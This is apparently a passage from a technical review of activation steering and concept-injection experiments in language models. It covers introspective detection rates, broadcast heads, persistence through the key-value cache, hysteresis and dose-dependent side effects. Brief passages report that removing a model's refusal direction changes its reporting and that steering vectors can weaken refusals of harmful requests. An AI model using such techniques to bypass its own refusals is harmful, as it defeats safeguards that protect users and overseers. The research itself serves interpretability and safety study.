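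To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position. When they did this over the widest band of layers, accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell to near zero. Accuracy barely fell on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage. On arithmetic problems, it fell less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

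This kind of selectivity follows from workspace theory, in which well-practised processing runs without the workspace. The selectivity also affects how to test for a shared threshold, because a task such as continuing a Spanish passage may not respond to the swap at any dose. That would not be evidence against a shared threshold among the tasks that do respond.

### How the information spreads

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for broadcasting in the model's weights. They fed single directions into the feed-forward part of the next layer and measured the gain, which is the size of the output relative to that for random directions. J-space directions had a gain of about 1 before the workspace layers and about 10 within them, and the gain fell again near the end of the model. The gain for directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout.

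The measurement is approximate because it tests each direction alone, while in normal use a direction is mixed with everything else in the activation. It also provides little evidence about thresholds, because a layer that multiplies every push by ten makes the response steeper but still a straight line.

Information also has to travel between positions in the text, and each layer has many attention heads that copy it, each in its own way. The researchers scored every head in the workspace layers on how strongly it passed on J-space directions and how recognisable those directions were afterwards, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Switching these off cut the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

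The damage was fairly specific. Removing the broadcast heads changed Claude's most likely next word at 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for removing random heads. The concept entered during the user's message and Claude reported it later, so something had to carry it forward, and the result shows that the broadcast heads did. The result would be the same whether these heads passed on every dose in proportion or only doses above some minimum.

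### Asking a model whether a vector was added

Experiments with injected concepts come closer to testing the second claim because they vary the dose. The experimenter tells a model that a "thought" may have been added to its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of Lindsey's trials, with almost no false alarms.

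Macar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, adding the vectors at layer 37 of 62. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Strength (α) | Replies that report an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | No injection | 0% |
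| Gemma3-27B | 2 | 10.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 4 | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 to 6 | Less than 25%, even at the best layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | At least 25% at the best layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | Hardly any coherent replies |

The injection layer affected Qwen's detection rate as much as the strength did. Averaged over strengths from 3.5 to 6, the rate was 53.9% for injections at layer 30 and 3.6% at layer 80.

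Macar and colleagues counted incoherent replies as failures to detect. Lederman and Mahowald excluded them and kept any strength at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer, so some of their rates may describe a small minority of replies.

The Gemma figures can be explained without a jump. The log-odds of a report rose from −2.1 at a strength of 2 to −0.5 at a strength of 4. A straight line through these two values gives a report rate of about 2% without injection, a little above the observed zero. But two doses are too few to rule out a jump, and an average over 500 concepts would hide jumps that occurred at different doses.

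The variation in detection rates across concepts looks more like a threshold. At a strength of 4, the model detected 55 of the 500 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 of them in none. Garlic and thunderstorms were among the easiest to detect, while the model never detected irony, silk or mirrors. Macar and colleagues call the distribution roughly bimodal. However, these are 500 different vectors tested at one strength, so the two clusters could come from differences in threshold between concepts. The other 382 concepts also had detection rates between those of the two groups.

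The direction of the vectors mattered more than their length, and differences in length don't explain the spread. Longer vectors delivered a larger dose at the same α, but the model detected them slightly less often (a rank correlation of −0.151). When the researchers moved gradually from the average vector of poorly detected concepts to that of well-detected ones, the detection rate followed an S-shaped curve. They interpret this as a threshold along that line, but a smooth rise in log-odds would produce the same curve.

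If injection ignited the network, a concept strong enough for one use should be available for others. At a strength of 4, Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of trials, but it named the right concept in 57.7% when the researchers began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. The concept was therefore often available for naming in cases where the model would have denied any injection. The concept also affected the wording of some denials. With "irony" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

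Macar and colleagues traced part of the difference between detection and naming to separate mechanisms. They split the output of each feed-forward layer into latents, using an auxiliary network similar to an SAE. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of latents became more active as the strength increased, each contributing a little evidence. In later layers, this activity suppressed a much smaller group of "gate" latents that favour the answer "no". Resetting the top 200 gates to their unsteered values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

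This circuit is the closest thing to a switch in these experiments, since it combines many weak signals into a yes-or-no answer. But it controls one particular answer and leaves naming the concept mostly intact, whereas ignition would make the concept available for both tasks. The most important gate was most active without steering and became less active as steering grew stronger in either direction. Macar and colleagues describe this pattern as an inverted V, which would leave no flat region at low doses.

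Lederman and Mahowald found a similar separation. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases, regardless of the concept injected. The model evidently had a signal that something was unusual, but not what it was. They also changed the model's first reply from "Ok" to the name of the concept. At the layers where this helped most, it raised correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4.

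### Whether the vector only makes "yes" likelier

A strong vector might simply disturb the model enough to make it answer "yes" more often. Macar and colleagues report that Victor Godet found evidence of this in Mistral-22B, where injection shifted the logits towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. If so, detection rates would show little more than that a dose was large enough to overcome a default "no".

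Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 20 plain questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. They injected the ten best-detected concepts at a range of layers and strengths, for 750 trials per question. On each question Qwen had answered "no" without injection, it answered "yes" in fewer than 3% of trials, except on one about a special interest in fruits (22.7%). Llama had one exception, the question of whether snakes have eyelids (11.2%).

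These low rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they aren't adjusted for the starting log-odds. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. A question that starts at −4 goes from 2% to 50%, while one that starts at −10 goes from almost zero to 0.2%. Questions about penguins probably start much further from zero than questions about the model's own activations, so the same push could change the answer about activations but not the one about penguins.

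Lederman and Mahowald addressed this problem by using the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. On the injection question, the vector greatly raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers, even when the model went on to answer "no". On the plain questions, the ratio stayed at or below its usual value in most layers. A push that favoured "yes" on every question would have raised the ratio on both kinds of question.

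Qwen made more false claims when the control questions were worded more like the original. With an injection at layer 30 and a strength of 6, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. In another control, the researchers showed Qwen a conversation with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

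Lederman and Mahowald accept that reports at those layers may reflect a bias towards "yes" in this type of conversation. They base their argument on the layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than another model's. Choosing layers by the size of this gap probably exaggerates it somewhat, but at these layers Qwen reported real injections more often than it made any of the false claims they tested.

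Macar and colleagues offer two further arguments. The first uses pairs of concepts, A and B. If the model reported an injection whenever a vector pointed towards "yes", adding A − B or B − A might work, but not both, because they point in opposite directions. Both worked for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts. Second, setting the 200 latents that most strongly promote "yes" back to their unsteered values made no meaningful difference to detection. Godet also found that a model could do better than chance on a version of the task without a yes-or-no answer.

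A general bias towards "yes" can't explain all the detections, though a bias specific to the wording probably explains many. A model that does detect an injection still needs a criterion for saying "yes", and training seems to set this criterion very high. Before the training that turned Gemma into an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. After that training, it gave no false alarms.

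Macar and colleagues then removed the direction associated with refusals from the finished model. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that training hides much of the model's ability to detect injections. Signal detection theory suggests that removing the direction may have only lowered the model's criterion for reporting an injection, without changing the internal signal. The model without the refusal direction has a sensitivity d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion k of about 1.5. An observer with the same sensitivity and a criterion of 3.0 would have 10.8% hits and about 0.1% false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from the original model's results.

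The onset dose for detection is therefore weak evidence of the dose at which the network first registers the vector. Detection also depends on the prompt's wording. Macar and colleagues report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding to the prompt accurate information about how a model might detect an injection.

### Routes that open only under a larger push

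Some of the evidence for broadcast relies on the Jacobian, which measures the effect of very small pushes and so could miss a route that opens only under a large one. A test for ignition needs to detect that kind of route.

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, explains the problem by treating a workspace as something to control. For any group of units in a network, one can ask which of its internal patterns the rest of the network can produce, and which of its patterns have an effect on the rest. Information passes through only if they are the same patterns. Kanai writes the amount that passes through as

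Q = C · A

where C is the group's capacity to receive and send, and A, between 0 and 1, is how well the two sets of patterns match. In a simulated network, a group made of two good receivers and two good senders had a capacity of 2.78, but an A of only 0.145, so Q was 0.40. A working mediator in the same network had a capacity of 3.70, an A of 0.98 and a Q of 3.62.

On this account, ignition would be a rapid rise in A once activity passes a certain level. The connections are there all along, but a gate keeps them from working together. One of Kanai's simulations has a gate with a threshold of 0.58 and a slope of 14. A simplified version shows why a derivative can't detect it. Let the output for a push of size x be

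output = x / (1 + exp(−14(x − 0.58)))

| Size of push | Output | Output predicted from the slope at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.0002 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The slope at a push of zero predicts almost no output for a push of any size, but at a push of 1, the actual output is more than 3,000 times larger than predicted.

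Kanai's remedy is to apply pushes of several sizes and divide each response by the size of the push:

[F(h + εv) − F(h)] / ε

Here F is the computation from the push to the output, v is the push's direction and ε is its size. If the network is linear, the result is the same for every ε. In Kanai's gated simulation, the result was highest when ε was about 1.05 and about a quarter lower when ε was 2, where the network was saturated. Kanai tested the theory on simulated networks and on recordings from macaque brains, so the study shows how a hidden gate could work, but not that language models have one.

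The Jacobian lens averages slopes at zero over ordinary prompts, so it would miss a route that was closed in all of them. If a route was open in some prompts, it would contribute to the average, but the lens could not show what size of push opens it. The concept swaps avoid this weakness because they are full-sized changes, but the researchers made them at only two strengths.

Gemma's gate latents became less active when the researchers pushed in either direction along a vector. The slope at zero would capture little of this response. If pushes of +α and −α have the same effect, the slopes on the two sides of zero cancel, and a Jacobian would show no effect on the gates even though a strong push clearly suppresses them.

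### A common-onset test

The direct way to test the second claim is to apply one vector at a range of doses to several unrelated tasks and see whether they begin to respond at the same dose. The tasks should have different log-odds before steering, so that a smooth effect and a shared switch predict different results.

Take three tasks whose correct steered answers start at log-odds of −2, −5 and −8. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of each per unit of dose, the answers reach a probability of 50% at widely separated doses. Now suppose that a shared switch adds 10 to all of them, nearly all of it between doses of 3 and 5:

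| Log-odds without steering | Dose for 50% with a smooth effect | Dose for 50% with a shared switch |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| −5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| −8 | 8 | 4.3 |

Comparing these doses is only a rough test, because tasks with similar starting points would reach 50% together even without a switch. The more reliable comparison subtracts each task's starting point:

shift(α) = log-odds(α) − log-odds(0)

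Tasks may also differ in how strongly they respond, so each task's shift should be divided by its shift at one working dose. If the effect is smooth, every task then follows the same straight line. If the tasks share a threshold, every curve stays near 0 and then rises to 1 at the same dose. If each task has its own threshold, the curves rise at different doses.

A response in many tasks is not enough, because collapse would also appear in all of them at about the same dose. In Kanai's simulations, a densely connected hub reached almost as many pairs of modules as the true mediator, but it passed on the same pattern whatever its input. A vector that pushed every answer towards "yes", or towards gibberish, would behave like that hub. Each task should therefore have its own correct steered answer, such as Beijing for the capital and the yuan for the currency. Steering with a random vector of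 the same length would show how much of the change comes from general disturbance.

The experiments described here cover only parts of this test. Macar and colleagues varied the strength but compared only two tasks, detecting a concept and naming it. Gurnee and colleagues tested their swaps on sixteen questions, at two strengths. Those sixteen questions would be a good place to start, since an experimenter could multiply the push in the swap formula by factors from 0 to 2 and record the log-odds of each answer at each factor.

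## Whether the steered state persists or is undone

Ignition in the brain outlasts the stimulus that triggered it because active areas keep exciting one another. In a language model, the steering vector is usually added again at every token, so an effect that lasts through a long answer may only mean that the steering is still on. Better evidence on whether the steered state persists or is undone comes from switching the vector off early, or from answers that return to normal while the steering continues.

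### Where feedback could arise

A transformer computes each token in one pass from the first layer to the last, so activity can't reverberate within a pass by returning to earlier layers, as it does in the brain. Later layers might still convert an added steering vector into activity that no longer depends on that vector. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one, which left in place whatever the layers in between had computed.

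The experiment used fourteen vectors for simple word tasks such as translation, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama 3.1 8B. In every case, subtracting the added vector in the middle of the network removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only if the vector stayed in place until block 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or block 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The middle layers had therefore not produced a state that could persist without the vector. Even an activation that lands in one of the basins Finlayson and colleagues mapped needs to be steered again at the next token, unless something carries the change forward.

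The generated text can make the effect of steering persist, because each token the model picks enters the first layer of the next pass. One mention of the Eiffel Tower can then lead to another, even without more steering.

The key-value cache can also carry a change forward. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The cache stores both. Steering at layer 15 changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that token, and all later tokens can read them. But each time the effect passes from one token to another through the cache, it moves up at least one layer, so it soon reaches the last layer. The cache can therefore preserve an effect of steering for a long time, but only the text can amplify it repeatedly.

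The cache can hold information beyond the words in the text. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a single edit to the cache that makes a model reason step by step afterwards. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports that habits a model learned in fine-tuning transfer to a related model that is given its cache. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model summarized its own reasoning and then lost access to the original reasoning. Recomputing the cache from the summaries alone lowered the model's score on 30 competition problems by 15 percentage points, although the text of the summaries was the same.

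Ordinary steering may use little of this capacity. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B with a vector that steers it away from doubts such as "Wait" and towards the next step. The vector was added only at paragraph breaks, at a relative dose of 1. To isolate the effect of the cache, Vitenko ran 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with steering and once without, keeping all 1.93 million tokens the same. Right after a steered break, steering multiplied the probability of the next token by a median of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

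This is good evidence that occasional steering edits leave almost no trace in the cache, but it doesn't show what happens when every token is edited. Vitenko cites work in which edits to every token accumulated until the output became incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

### Switching the vector off

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and then stopped. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a maths problem. Steering just one token often gave much of the control that steering throughout did. Similarly, in *COLD-Steer* (2026), steering every generated token in Llama 2 7B did not consistently beat steering the prompt alone.

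Brief steering can still be strong. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration, and models can be steered much more strongly at a single position than at many. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest usable steering factor in a Gemma model was 50 at the last prompt token, 5 at all prompt tokens and 3 at all tokens.

In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, the text is enough to explain the persistence. The steered model began its reply to a request for drug synthesis with "Sorry", and a refusal naturally follows that word. The formatting tasks are harder to explain, because the model reasoned at length between the push and the final answer. Its reasoning may already have used the intended style, or the cache may have preserved some of the push. Zhu and Zhu leave the question open. Vitenko's replay could help answer it by running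 the finished reply through the model with and without the opening push and comparing the probabilities of the late tokens.

Shih and colleagues found a clear case in which an internal edit lasted. They trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each move, then altered the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written token. In one version of the task, the model's next three states each followed the altered record in about 86% of cases. The cache had to carry the edit only until the model wrote the next state, because the text then contained it.

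### Recovery while steering continues

A model can also leave a steered state while the dose stays constant. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie and colleagues gave five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering every generated token with an SAE latent for something unrelated, such as cooking terms. They excluded latents that had abstract labels or were active in the model's normal answers. Low doses had hardly any effect and high doses produced nonsense or repetition, so they set each latent's dose in between. At these doses, a judge model gave first attempts an average of 30 points out of 100, compared with about 90 without steering.

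At these doses, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself. In one example, it was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge gave the first attempt a score of 0 and the second a score of 75, although the second still included a stray reference to optics.

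Under steering, the 70B model restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of all responses the last attempt scored higher than the first. McKenzie and colleagues call this recovery endogenous steering resistance. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, and no model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate in the 70B model (3.6%), so the effect isn't limited to SAE latents. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it may have missed cases where smaller models returned to the subject without one.

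To separate noticing an error from recovering from it, the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of a derailed answer, presented as its own. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted on the same questions in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

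The other control tested whether on-topic text alone keeps the model on topic afterwards. The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and scored continuations under the same steering:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic beginning of the same length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The borrowed beginning accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the correction may be a more effective context than ordinary on-topic text, or that correcting activates mechanisms that resist the steering vector. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the natural corrections came only from responses that had improved, whereas the borrowed beginnings led to both good and bad continuations.

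Some evidence suggests that the model's internal processes contribute to restarts. Setting 26 latents associated with self-correction to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random latents did not reduce it. But about half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on text that stayed on topic, so they don't form a simple error detector.

### Two states or a mixture

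McKenzie and colleagues report that first attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, which looks like two states. An average score of 30 could therefore mean that a third of the answers scored 90 and the rest scored zero. But the scores pool many questions and latents, so the split could come from differences between questions. Setting the dose separately for each latent makes the latents' average scores similar, but a single latent may still derail the answers to some questions and not others.

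The dose needed varies widely between latents. When the researchers gave all latents the same dose, restarts peaked at 2.7%, because that dose was too strong for some and too weak for others. Successful recoveries peaked at 1.0%, at a dose slightly below the average threshold. That is about two of the roughly 226 responses at that dose, too few to show how narrow the dose range for recovery is.

Repeating one question with one latent at one dose would remove the mixture, but the random choice of the first few words could still split the answers. The continuation scores support this explanation, because they more than tripled at the same dose when the answer started with a borrowed on-topic beginning. The effect of the dose therefore depends on the text already in the answer.

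### From calm to storm and back

Hysteresis is a stronger form of this dependence, in which a state is harder to leave than to enter. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) report something resembling this in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, where steered text moved easily from calm to storm but less easily back. For an art installation, they had Llama 3.2 3B continue Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* endlessly, with its own output fed back as input. An artist rated the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and the researchers made a mean-difference vector from the calm and stormy ones. They tried relative doses from 0.05 to 0.5 at all 28 layers, starting from five calm and five stormy passages, and scored the results with a linear probe trained on the artist's ratings.

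Hysteresis means that the same dose gives different results depending on whether it is reached from below or from above. These scores don't yet show that, because each came from a single continuation of a fresh passage, and the two directions were tested with opposite pushes.

Unequal starting points could produce the same asymmetry. If the log-odds of stormy text are −2 after a calm passage and +4 after a stormy one, reaching even odds takes twice as large a push from the stormy passage, even if the response to steering is linear and doesn't depend on earlier steering. Such a difference is plausible for a prompt about a ship in a typhoon. The probe may also contribute, because Wei and colleagues warn that it can score degenerate text as a violent storm. Strong steering damages text in both directions, and the damage would look like success when steering toward stormy text and failure when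 steering back to calm text.

### How much feedback hysteresis needs

Text can feed back on itself without creating two stable states. Let x be the share of recent passages that show a trait, and suppose that the next passage shows it with

log-odds = −7 + α + gx

where α is the dose and g is the strength of the feedback. A logistic curve has a maximum slope of ¼, so the text can settle at two different levels only if g is greater than 4. With less feedback, it settles at the same level whether the dose is rising or falling.

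| Feedback g | Trait takes over as the dose rises | Trait disappears as the dose falls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gradual change | Same curve in reverse |
| 6 | At a dose of 4.4 | At a dose of 3.6 |
| 8 | At a dose of 4.1 | At a dose of 1.9 |

With g = 8 and a dose of 3, the trait appears in about 2% of passages when the text starts without it and persists in about 98% when the text starts full of it.

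Two sets of measurements allow a rough estimate of g. Wei and colleagues had the unsteered model continue contexts of ten passages. When all ten were clean, 82% of the continuations were clean, compared with 28% when all ten were degenerate, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Steering constantly away from degeneration had no detectable effect, but they used a small dose. Detecting bad continuations and regenerating them raised the share of clean text in contaminated contexts by about 15 percentage points.

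In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured persistence in conversations without steering. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time if they had just refused and 33% if they had just complied, a difference of 2.9 in log-odds. However, neighbouring requests were similar, so many would have received the same response regardless of the previous answer. When the researchers kept the request fixed in Llama 3.1 8B and varied only the previous answer, the difference fell to about 0.7, and to 0.4 on a second set.

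All of these estimates are below 4, which suggests that text feedback prolongs a behaviour without making it permanent. Longer contexts may strengthen this feedback. In Wei and colleagues' longest runs, the model read its last 100 passages, and 79% to 92% of the text was degenerate when no probe filtered it.

### An up-and-down sweep

A direct test would raise the dose in small steps while the model writes one continuous text, then lower it through the same steps. Schedules that start strong and fade, as in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), cover only the way down. The highest dose should stay below collapse, because degenerate text tends to continue by itself. At each step, the experimenter would score only the newly written passages. The size of the loop is the area between the two curves:

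A = ∫ (response on the way down − response on the way up) dα

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar area for agents whose mood the researchers stored outside the model. The area was zero when they removed the stored mood.

The sweep needs to be run at two or more speeds to distinguish a system with two stable states from one that adjusts slowly. Both trace a loop, but the slowly adjusting system's loop shrinks towards nothing as the sweep slows down. The loop between two stable states keeps some width, unless random variation causes early jumps, an effect that *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes for a model of technology adoption.

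To find out where any memory lies, the experimenter would pause at each dose on the way down and continue the text in four ways, all at that dose:

| Continuation | Earlier text | Keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | Kept |
| Cleaned cache | Kept | Recomputed without steering |
| Borrowed text | Replaced by unsteered text with the same trait | Computed without steering |
| Fresh start | Only the original prompt | Computed without steering |

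A difference between the ordinary continuation and the cleaned cache would come from the stored keys and values. If the trait persisted with both the cleaned cache and the borrowed text but not with the fresh start, the words in the context would be sustaining it, whoever wrote them. A sweep with a random vector of the same length would show how far the text drifts even when the vector doesn't target the trait. *Layered Mutability* (2026) illustrates the need for this control. Researchers changed an agent's description of itself and then restored it, but the agent's replies stayed almost as far from the originals as they had been before the restoration. Accumulated memories could explain this, but it could also happen if any change in context alters the wording.

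Wei and colleagues already ran something close to this sweep. In their static runs, the intended storm intensity alone determined the layer and dose, and this intensity rose and fell several times within one text. The runs covered five speeds, over 32 to 8,464 passages. Comparing the probe's scores at the same intended intensity on the rising and falling stretches would give a first estimate of the loop. The comparison would have to exclude degenerate passages, which made up 65% of the static runs at the middle speed.

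## How side effects grow with dose

The degenerate passages in the *Typhoon* runs show one kind of side effect, collapse. The other two kinds can appear in text that still reads well. General degradation is a broad loss of ability, in which the model predicts ordinary text less well and gets more exam questions wrong. An off-target effect is an unintended change in a particular behaviour, such as angrier text from a vector for sadness.

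Researchers had noticed these side effects by 2024. That year, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet to reduce social biases. They found unpredictable off-target effects, and a loss of coherence at extreme doses, according to *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Stickland and colleagues found that large doses could harm a model about as much as halving its pretraining compute, according to Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

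### A linear benefit and a quadratic cost

There is a simple argument that small doses give more benefit relative to their side effects. The intended shift in log-odds grows in proportion to α, while the average loss grows in proportion to α² when α is near zero. Halving a small dose therefore halves the benefit but cuts the loss to a quarter. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into two theorems in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

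The first theorem concerns the benefit. Let B be the probability of an answer that shows the wanted behaviour minus the probability of one that doesn't, so that B runs from −1 to 1. If the push, by the time it reaches the last layer, cleanly separates the two kinds of answer, then

B(α) ≥ tanh(mα + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the value without steering and m depends on the model and the vector. This means that the log-odds of the wanted behaviour rise by at least 2m per unit of dose.

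The second theorem concerns the cost, measured as the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Wolf and colleagues assume that the push moves the logits of the likely answers at random. In its tightest form, their upper limit on P is

P(α) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + ½s²α²))

where P₀ is the probability without steering and s is the strength of the noise per unit of dose. With P₀ = 90% and s = 0.5, the limit is 88.9% at a dose of 1, 85.7% at 2 and 75% at 4. The first doubling of the dose raises the loss from 1.1 points to 4.3.

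An example with two equally likely wrong answers shows where the square comes from. Suppose noise raises one answer's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The softmax multiplies the first answer's weight by 1.65 and the second's by 0.61, so their total weight grows by 13%. If the noise is twice as large, the total grows by 54%, about four times as much. One answer always gains more weight than the other loses, but the two changes nearly cancel when the noise is small.

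Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, using behaviours such as agreeing with racist statements. B followed a tanh curve, and the probability of correct answers to exam questions in law, genetics and computer science fell roughly as a parabola. At a dose of 2.5, B had changed sign for every behaviour, while the probability of correct answers had fallen only moderately. The predicted shapes matched the results better than the predicted constants did, since fitting the curves gave m between 0.5 and 3, whereas estimates from the last layer's activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

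### Why a low dose may not be enough

The bargain is in log-odds, and users see behaviour. Take the earlier example of a behaviour that starts at log-odds of −7 and gains 1 per unit of dose, and let the damage be α² in arbitrary units:

| Dose | Probability of the behaviour | Damage | Percentage points gained per unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3% | 12 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 50% | 49 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 73% | 64 | 1.1 |
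| 10 | 95% | 100 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 99.9% | 196 | 0.5 |

Halving the dose from 7 to 3.5 removes three quarters of the damage and nearly all of the steered behaviour. The most efficient dose is about 8, just past the middle of the rise in behaviour. Below that, steering still causes damage, but the shift in behaviour is barely noticeable.

A low dose produces a large shift for little damage when the behaviour is already common. If the behaviour starts at 50%, one unit of dose raises it to 73% and causes one unit of damage. Gaining the same 23 points from a start of 0.1% takes a dose of 5.8 and causes 34 units of damage. Wolf and colleagues make the same point about their first theorem, noting that when B₀ is very close to −1, the dose has to build up before the linear effect appears. This pattern does not require a threshold in the network. A real plateau would worsen the tradeoff, because the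 wanted shift would then be small at low doses even in log-odds.

### Off-target effects scale with the benefit

The α² rule describes an average over a large amount of text and may not hold for a particular behaviour. If a steering vector overlaps with the direction for anger, the log-odds of angry text should shift in proportion to α, just as those of the intended behaviour do. Halving the dose then halves both shifts but leaves their ratio unchanged, so making the steering more selective requires a better vector rather than a lower dose.

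Steering towards one concept tends to shift others according to how close they are in meaning. When Bigelow and colleagues steered a model's ratings of short stories towards sadness, its ratings for anger rose and its ratings for happiness fell. The distance between two emotions on a map made from the model's unsteered ratings predicted how much steering one would shift the other, with a correlation of 0.65. For story genres, the correlation was 0.42.

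In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers. In Qwen3 32B, a vector for toxic language also made summaries more negative, but a vector for sentiment did not seem to make them more toxic. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because negative text is not inherently toxic. It may also be because unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity, so the sentiment vector could have raised the log-odds of toxicity without producing a single toxic summary. A rare side effect can therefore have its own onset dose, and a test below that dose will miss it.

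Other overlaps are hard to guess. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on everything they had not tried to change. Their summary score is the root mean square of those changes:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on this measure. Social behaviours (such as flattery and keeping the user talking) and moral and political judgements changed by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the vector was made for another purpose. Reasoning scores are therefore a poor check for off-target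 effects, because they can stay almost constant while other behaviours change substantially.

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. When they dropped this limit, steering towards some targets became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the push's size, so the limit works roughly like a cap on dose. However, without the limit, the chosen layers could also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

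### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark score can fall because of general degradation, an off-target effect or collapse. Sprejer and colleagues' results include at least general degradation and collapse. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that takes a description such as "be funny" and chooses SAE latents and strengths to match. Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice MMLU questions, reasoning step by step, under 14 such descriptions.

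| | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, steered | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | Llama 3.3 70B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 46% | 87% | 73% |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Requested behaviour (out of 5) | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

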